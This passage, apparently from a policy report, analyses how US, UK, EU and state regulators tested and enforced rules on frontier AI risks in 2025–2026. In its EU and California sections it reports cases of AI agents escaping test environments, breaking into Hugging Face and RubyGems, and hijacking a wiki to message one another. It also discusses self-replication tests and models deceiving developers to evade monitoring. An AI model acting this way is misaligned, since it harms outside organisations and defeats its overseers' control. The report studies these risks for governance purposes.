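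The security agencies already had a large role in this plan. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, had 120 days to develop classified tests of how much models could help with cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy led the work on nuclear risks. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute had to report to the president at least once a year, but the memorandum did not require it to publish any test results.

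A month later the institute set up a taskforce to coordinate this work. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the NSA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. NIST listed the taskforce's subjects as nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, critical infrastructure, conventional military abilities "and more". It did not mention autonomy.

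In November and December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. The reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The AI development tests are relevant to loss of control because a model that can do AI research might help build its successors, but they don't show whether a model would resist control.

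### A new name and a shorter list

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he kept the center as industry's main contact in government and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it work the institute had not had, such as comparing American AI with that of adversaries and opposing burdensome foreign regulation.

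The new list omitted autonomy, discrimination and privacy. The center was to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in systems built by adversaries. The words "such as" allowed for other risks, though "demonstrable" made some harder to include than others. A tester can run a model's attack code to demonstrate that it works. Demonstrating that a model would evade its developer's control in some future situation is much harder, because a model that behaves well in the test might still evade control later.

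Observers at the time mostly thought little had changed. FedScoop wrote that the body's main role was "more or less the same", and MacKenzie, on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the survival of its core mission in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. They were right about weapons and hacking, which the institute had already been testing for.

But from June 2025 to June 2026, NSM-25 was still in force and still listed autonomy, so a presidential memorandum gave the center a task that its own department had left out of its mission. This part of the American case looks most like implementation drift. Confirming it would require knowing whether the center did less work on autonomy after the announcement, and its public statements don't make that clear.

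### More than 40 evaluations

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the center's director. The White House removed him after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

On 5 May the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers learn that its refusals work but not what information an attacker could get by bypassing them.

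The figure of 40 evaluations is good evidence that the center kept testing after its name changed. It is much weaker evidence of what the center tested for, because NIST gave only the total. The public could not have checked this either, since the center had published reports on only a few of the evaluations.

The center still had plenty of support that spring. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. In Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, called the center the "right institutional home" for this work. The taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies. Later that month, however, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements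 without explanation, Transformer reports.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 put three departments in charge of frontier model testing: the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for companies.

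The benchmark assesses only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models qualify. The three departments had to consult NIST and several White House officials when they designed the benchmark and the framework. NIST is not among those the NSA director must consult about whether a model qualifies. The order doesn't mention CAISI, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control.

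A model that is excellent at breaking into networks would probably be a covered frontier model. A model that is mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be covered, however dangerous it was, so the framework would give the government no early access to it. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreement with the company that trained it.

Hacking tests indirectly cover part of the risk of losing control of an AI model. A model that can break into other people's networks may also be able to break out of its developer's, so the tests measure one ability it would need to escape, but not whether it would try.

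Under the framework, companies may give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offers three days complies. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days. The order also rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25 and rescinded its associated guidance, removing the only explicit presidential instruction to test for autonomy. The new memorandum is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention the center. It requires AI that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders research to that end. But these provisions concern systems the government uses, so they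 do not address the risk that a company's new model could escape its developer before any agency adopts it.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The instruction came amid worry that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

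The departments finished their framework at about the deadline of 1 August, according to an official cited in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, officials showed it to more than ten companies at a closed meeting. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that some participants were still discussing whether to meet again to settle details, so the text may not have been quite final.

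Some of the framework's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that officials had told the companies the government would not test open models under the framework for the time being. This is a large exemption for anyone worried about catastrophe, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

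CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. Around the end of October, the administration nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

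### CAISSI in November 2026

The center changed its name again that autumn. On 29 September the president ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term, "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Soon afterwards the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

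ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, found that Fall had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director. Other staff had left too. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked the center to report informally to a White House office. The center had stopped publishing its research, and its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

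At least one document, the October guidance with the NSA and CISA, does discuss AI agents that escape their controls, but it gives no test results.

The table shows what the American body did about each danger. "Probably" means that the danger was in the body's mission and general testing continued, but there was no public confirmation that the testing covered that danger.

| Period | Danger | In its mission? | Tests? | Published results? |
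|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Late 2024 | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, at least for biology | Yes, for biology |
| Late 2024 | Loss of control | Yes, as "system autonomy" | Partly, through tests of AI development | Yes, for those tests |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Chinese models |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Probably | None known |
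| June 2025 to May 2026 | Loss of control | In NSM-25 but not in the department's list | Unknown | None known |
| June to November 2026 | Cyberattacks | Yes, but the NSA director decides which models are covered | Probably | No |
| June to November 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, under the 2025 list | Probably | No |
| June to November 2026 | Loss of control | Not by name | Unknown | Guidance only |

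### The case for the security agencies

Officials had a good reason to pay more attention to hacking. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could look for weaknesses in their software. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

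Secrecy can also keep dangerous methods from criminals. Suppose testers find that a cheap model breaks into a simulated hospital network in two out of ten attempts, but in seven out of ten if they divide the job into small steps. Publishing the finding would warn hospitals that the model is dangerous, but it would also teach criminals to divide the job into small steps. If the report left out the method, other researchers couldn't check the result.

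Unlike a standards agency, the NSA also tracks how foreign governments break into networks, and it can test models against weaknesses that nobody has made public. Lutnick's list has CAISI lead only unclassified evaluations, although CAISI's agreements with companies also support testing in classified environments. The Biden administration had already given the NSA the classified cyber tests, and in 2026 the NSA director also gained the authority to decide which models count.

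Some people told the Associated Press that a reporting line closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. With so little money and no permanent director, the center needs a protector.

### Objections to the halt and the order

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the halt in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the effort to secure critical infrastructure, praised the NSA's expertise, and did not ask the administration to reverse the order. He argued that open findings help American researchers and developers, and that the center's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the administration to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible".

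Budd's argument is strongest for reports that would be of little use to attackers. Warning American companies about security flaws in a Chinese model helps them choose a different one, and the government could publish the warning without explaining how to exploit the flaws. The fear of teaching criminals justifies withholding some results and methods, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding all of them. Budd wanted the same thing as many people who worry about catastrophe, but his reason was national competitiveness, and he never mentioned pandemics or loss of control.

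The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that, under the order, companies might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, and the review period might be too short to find the risks. The order also relied on existing budgets, so it was unclear who would pay for some of the new work. The report described the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

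Critics also worry that if the center's staff answer to the White House, officials there could soften or bury an awkward finding, perhaps to please technology companies, and nobody outside would know. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration had gutted agencies and was too open to outside interests for the public to trust its oversight.

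This matters more because the government can put a lot of pressure on companies outside the voluntary framework. According to 高, an export-control order from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its top models offline in mid-June, and at the end of the month OpenAI limited the first release of a new series to trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using, which a company would need to know to dispute such a decision.

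Most of these objections are about secrecy and fairness. The order also contains no test for biological weapons, although the officials who stopped the reports while carrying it out were reportedly worried about such weapons. This omission got less attention, though it probably matters more for catastrophic risk.

### The British institute

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, almost four months before the American change. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Rights groups therefore suffered a setback in Britain as well as in the United States, much as they did in the EU code.

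The institute continued to research loss of control under its new name and published its work. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without help, such as obtaining money, computing power or its own weights. In July it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, said the best models' success rate on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

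It was still publishing in the summer of 2026. Shortly before the closed meeting in Washington, it warned in a report that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in tests, according to 高. The report came out less than two months after CAISI had to stop publishing its own results.

A testing body can change "safety" to "security" in its name and still work on loss of control. The British institute had treated loss of control as a security problem from early on. It also had enough money to study several dangers at once, so a new crime team did not have to take staff from the autonomy team. Transformer describes the institute as its government's primary office for frontier AI, unlike the American center. In Washington, at least three departments and several White House offices wanted that role.

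### New politicians or agency incentives

The American changes of June 2025 fit coalitional drift well. A new president appointed a new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who rewrote the testing body's mission within five months of the inauguration. Given Lutnick's remarks about censorship, the loss of work on discrimination is hard to explain any other way. But the focus on weapons and hacking was already present in Biden's memorandum and in the taskforce of November 2024, so the new government kept that purpose and removed others.

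The same president and commerce secretary were still in office in June 2026, so a change of government can't explain that month's events. One danger had become more visible, however. Mythos alarmed officials about hacking, and they responded with an order on it. The multitask model predicts this sort of response to a near-miss, including the lack of any benefit for work on biological weapons. But the model was built to describe agencies, and here it was mostly the politicians above the agency who responded to visible results.

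Rivalry between departments helps explain who got the work. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and that he had clashed with Cairncross. The order put the Treasury first among the three departments in charge. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Running the tests gives a department control over the results, and CAISI was badly placed to keep that role because it had no statutory basis and its director was only weeks into the job.

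Industry capture is a weaker explanation. OpenAI called for a stronger center a week before the halt became public, and the software association had backed it in May. If companies had been in full control, the center would probably have kept its role, though they may well have liked the exemption for open models and the voluntary terms.

Events in the autumn of 2026 are a further hint that officials pay more attention to a risk when it is visible. Over the summer, several companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. In September, the president asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, and the October guidance on uninstructed actions followed. Although the politicians were the same, loss of control got more official attention than at any time since the new administration took office. It is unclear whether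 the attention will last or lead to tests.

New politicians may also have mattered in Britain, where the Labour government had been in office for only seven months when it renamed an institute that its Conservative predecessor had created. Still, the comparison shows that a new government can keep working on loss of control even if it drops work on bias.

### The fate of each task

NSM-25 is the best starting point for the American body because it was the fullest list of tasks a president had given that body. The table shows the position in November 2026.

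| Task | Fate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US tests for help with cyberattacks | Operating in secret | The benchmark is classified, and the center reportedly continues its own tests without publishing them |
| US tests for biological and chemical weapons | Probably operating in secret | They are still on the center's 2025 list, but the 2026 order gives them no support |
| US tests for autonomy | Repealed | The department left them out in 2025 and the president rescinded the memorandum in 2026 |
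| US tests for discrimination and other risks to rights | Repealed | The same two steps removed them |
| British tests for loss of control | Operating | The institute runs them and publishes results |

The table has no row for the halt on publishing because neither NSM-25 nor the agreements with companies required the center to publish test results. Publishing them was only customary, so officials could stop without breaking any rule.

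The conclusion about autonomy testing is the least certain. The repeal removed the instruction to test for autonomy, but CAISI may still run such tests on its own initiative, since the 2025 list doesn't forbid them. The president's June memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days. If the annex assigns autonomy testing to the NSA or another agency, the work has moved there and is being done in secret.

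## What regulators choose to enforce

CAISI can test AI models but can't punish the companies that build them. The EU, California and New York have given that power to offices that choose which cases to open. Their choices can cause implementation drift. If an office fines companies for missing documents but never checks whether their models are dangerous, companies will put their effort into documents.

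### One evaluation or thirty paperwork cases

Suppose an enforcement team of six people has 1,200 working days a year between them. A documentation case, such as a missing report, takes 20 days and has a nine-in-ten chance of proving a violation. A thorough evaluation of one model takes 600 days, because the team has to get access, build tests and argue with the company about the results, and it has a one-in-four chance of proving a violation.

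If the team takes only documentation cases, it can finish 60 of them and prove 54 violations. If it also evaluates one model, it has time for only 30 documentation cases and proves 27 violations. The team gives up 27 proven violations for a one-in-four chance of proving one through the evaluation, so the evaluation is worthwhile only if that violation would matter more than 108 missing documents. A serious risk of catastrophe could easily matter that much. But a legislator who reads the team's annual reports would see the number of proven violations fall by about half, and might well ask what had gone wrong.

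Regulators have less incentive to favor documentation cases when a law covers few companies. If it covers only 30, the team can open one documentation case against each and still have 600 days left for an evaluation. Easy cases will therefore probably crowd out hard ones more under New York City's law on hiring tools, which applies to employers across the city, than under a law on frontier models.

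An accident can also make a hard case easier. Suppose a company admits that its model broke out of a test and attacked somebody. Investigators now know where to look, so the case might take 100 days and succeed three times out of four. On average, the team would prove 0.75 serious violations instead of 4.5 documentation violations, so a serious violation needs to matter only six times as much to justify the case.

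Paperwork has some value, since an evaluator who knows which safeguards a company uses can test those first. It becomes a problem when the office never moves on from paperwork to testing.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) sets out the new powers, which the Commission exercises through its AI Office:

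- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
- Article 101 lets it fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Before it issues an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding, so some cases may end in negotiated commitments instead of an order.

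For harder cases, a regulation that entered into force on 10 August sets out how companies must give access to a model, how the Commission selects independent experts and how it runs proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office is shorter of staff than of legal powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Both unit figures are well below the 100 that the chairs of the code of practice had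 asked for.

At 600 person-days per evaluation, 36 people could evaluate 12 models a year if they did nothing else. The code's chairs expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under its safety chapter, so the unit is not far too small for the job. But its members also have to read companies' reports, answer complaints and prepare legal cases, and the companies can hire far more people to argue with them.

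The office has outside help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which by 10 September had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The European Commission has also appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts who can alert the office to systemic risks. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who all helped to write the code's safety chapter. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. People focused on catastrophic risk can therefore still influence how the EU carries out the rules, though the panel only advises.

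### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He had found the office "very cooperative" before August, but thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

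More companies got questions about copyright than about safety. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies. Many had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none, although the Act requires one.

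A missing summary is about the easiest violation to find, because an official only has to look at the company's website. The numbers therefore fit the paperwork example, but they don't prove that copyright took most of the office's time, since thirty similar letters may take less work than one set of detailed questions about a company's security.

The Commission may at first have been gentlest with some of the most capable developers. Virkkunen said it had not sent formal requests for information to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. KIberblick adds that most requests went to companies without such informal contact, and that in mid-September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Informal talks can produce information quickly, but a company has a stronger reason to answer a formal request accurately because it can be fined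 for a misleading answer.

The office also opened three channels for complaints and reports, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected violation. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain that its provider has not met its duties, and people who work with a provider can confidentially report the provider.

These channels may direct the office towards some dangers more than others. A company that needs better documentation for its product knows what is missing and will say so, but nobody outside a laboratory is likely to notice that its tests for biological weapons risks were poor. The whistleblower channel therefore matters most for catastrophic risks.

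### Learning of an incident from a blog

In July 2026, before the Commission could enforce anything, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face reported that an AI agent system had attacked it but did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

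In another incident, OpenAI's systems infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, in May, but the public did not learn of the company's role until researchers published their findings in September. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

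The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. However, the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The argument for reporting is that an AI system attacked an outside organisation without permission, and the duty exists to bring such events to light. OpenAI could answer that a four-day freeze on new accounts did nobody serious harm.

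OpenAI did report a third incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to message one another. The incident happened in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Officials can still learn what happened from a report that arrives months late, but by then they have no chance to limit the damage.

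### Whether the Act covers models in testing

In both the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents, the agents came from inside the company, not from a customer's product. This creates a legal problem because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that this exemption probably puts the July attack outside the reporting duty. Herbosch (2026), a member of the Commission's scientific panel, argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the attack but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

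The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the provider retires the model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, was less sure. He pointed out that the Act is a product law, built around ideas such as placing something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on what the AI Office can do about a model that is not for sale.

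Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which could be read to cover a test that ends with a break-in at another company. But the phrase more naturally describes a company deliberately trying out a product on real users, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test environment.

Whether the exemption covers internal use matters a great deal for loss of control. Suppose a company trains a model in January, uses it internally to write code and run experiments, and releases it in October. If the exemption covers those nine months, the company has no obligations to the AI Office during the period when its staff understand the model least. The code does little to fill this gap, because its chairs had already dropped a measure on models that companies use only internally. If the Commission or a court read the Act this narrowly, the Act would lose much of its protection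 against loss of control even though its text had not changed.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since researchers run thousands of small experiments and few need a regulator's attention. Benifei himself wanted clearer rules and fines to discourage irresponsible companies, not a ban on research. The exemption is harder to defend for a powerful model with internet access, because an experiment on it can harm people who never agreed to take part.

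### From questions towards formal cases

The Commission's tone changed after the incidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said providers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases. In mid-October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic's model had gained unauthorised access to three of those organisations.

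Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Officials asked about containment as well as whether the paperwork was complete. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the office's security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

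Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that withdrawing a model from the market has limits, because the company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators check whether companies keep their promises under the code and consider restricting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems.

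On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the AI Office was preparing the first formal cases under the Act, against OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The office had not opened them by 5 December. It could do so later that month, though the decision may slip into January.

If the cases go ahead, the EU's first formal proceedings against model providers will concern loss of control, even though most of its first letters concerned copyright. The example of the six-person team helps explain why. The companies admitted what their agents had done, so officials don't have to prove it with months of tests. The same reasoning suggests that enforcement on biological weapons is unlikely, because no similar accident has exposed a company's failings.

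The charges regulators choose will matter as much as the subject of the case. Officials could accuse a company of reporting an incident late, which they can prove by comparing two dates, or of failing to reduce a systemic risk, which requires technical evidence about its safeguards. A fine for late reporting would encourage prompt reports but would not settle how securely a company has to contain a model.

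### Whether signatories follow the code

There is little public evidence on how well signatories follow the code of practice, because their full reports go only to the AI Office. Outsiders mostly learn of failures through accidents.

The RubyGems incident is an example. OpenAI, which has signed the code, missed the code's deadline by months if the incident counted as serious. Otherwise, the company followed the code on that point, and the public still heard nothing until researchers investigated. The documents the office found insufficient are another warning sign, but a company can answer questions badly and still run careful tests.

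Some parts of the code also remain unclear. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, interprets companies' commitment to assign responsibility for systemic risks within their own organisations and gives them a checklist for carrying it out. Such guidance should make later enforcement easier, because companies will find it harder to claim that they misunderstood the commitment, but it came more than a year after the duties began to apply.

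### California's SB 53

California's and New York's laws on frontier models mainly address catastrophic risk and contain no copyright duties, so the officials who enforce them can't neglect catastrophic risk in favour of copyright. They can still enforce the easy parts of these laws and neglect the hard ones.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic published one in December 2025. The state has little control over what a framework contains, because the law gives the overseeing agency no broad power to write rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Much of what a company has to do therefore depends on how it words its own framework.

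In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI denied any violation and said that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and a company that writes its own duties benefits when the wording is vague.

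The Midas Project could make its accusation because the framework was public, which is an advantage over the EU's system. But it couldn't sue OpenAI, because only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. The fine is also small for a company of OpenAI's size, at most $1 million per violation. The EU's 3% fine would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

The duty to report incidents is narrower in California than in Europe. DWT lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" in New York's law, which largely follows California's:

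- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

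The attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face caused no reported injuries. A catastrophic risk under these laws involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the attacks only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the last item describes. One could argue that they did, since they escaped an environment built to contain them, but exploiting a flaw in a test environment is not obviously deception.

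A company could obey the state laws without ever telling a regulator about an AI agent that broke into another company. Legislators set the reporting thresholds high so that developers would not have to report every software bug, but as a result regulators may not hear about near-misses that could help them prevent a disaster. After an escape, the attorney general would do better to rely on the company's framework. If the company promised in it to keep models contained during tests and did not, it may have broken the law even though nobody was hurt.

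### New York's new office

New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in March 2026, applies from 1 January 2027. The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will enforce it. The department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) handles registration and incident reports. The attorney general can sue large developers for violations such as failing to submit a report or making false statements about catastrophic risk.

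DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit had a leader but was still hiring. Besides the RAISE Act, it will enforce other AI safety laws, help investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office and develop policy proposals, so it will have to divide its time between frontier models and other work.

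New York's officials will have several means of enforcement that California's lack. DWT notes that the department can write rules as needed to carry out the law. It could use those rules to define a vague phrase before a dispute arises, or to narrow it, as New York City's consumer department did in its rules on hiring tools. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the public will also be able to report incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

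Large developers also have to pay a share of DIGIT's operating costs. That should protect its work on frontier models somewhat, because the department doesn't have to take the money from bank supervision. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, which should help it address hacking and the theft of model weights. Its experience with biological weapons, or with models that evade control, is less obvious.

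DIGIT itself could still focus on enforcing paperwork requirements. It can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, which must list details such as the company's addresses and owners. An official can see at once that a statement is missing. Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Someone with technical training has to read those summaries to notice what a company has left out.

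The summaries could be the most valuable part of the law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that companies often run more advanced models internally than the ones they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of an unreleased research model. New York's law explicitly covers the risks of internal use, but lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's does.

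Nobody can yet judge how well the law works. Registration before the deadline will show only that companies can meet a filing requirement. Better evidence would be a rule that settles a disputed term, a question from DIGIT about a weak risk summary, or a lawsuit over a company's failure to follow its own framework. DIGIT's first annual report on incidents isn't due until January 2028.

### Confidential incident reports

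California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so journalists can't obtain them through records requests. Both states will publish only anonymised totals, and California's first public summary is due from January 2027.

Companies are probably franker in confidential reports. A company that expects its report to become public will have its lawyers remove anything embarrassing, including details that officials need.

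When a state publishes only the total number of incidents, outsiders can't tell whether its office acts on reports or just files them away. If California reported four incidents for 2026 without names or outcomes, even an attentive legislator couldn't tell whether four companies each had one problem and fixed it, or one company had the same problem four times and the state did nothing.

Regulators can reduce this problem by sharing reports with one another. Narayan proposes that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The public still wouldn't see the reports, but a second office might notice a pattern that the first one missed, or ask why nobody had acted.

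### Where the effort has gone

The EU has done the most so far, but its enforcement is further along for catastrophic risks than for discrimination. The subjects Virkkunen described in August and October were security, outside evaluation, monitoring and copyright, not discrimination. Many of the Act's protections against discrimination are in its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, which national authorities will mostly enforce. Lawmakers have postponed those rules, and most countries do not yet have an enforcer in place. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission about their single point of contact for market surveillance.

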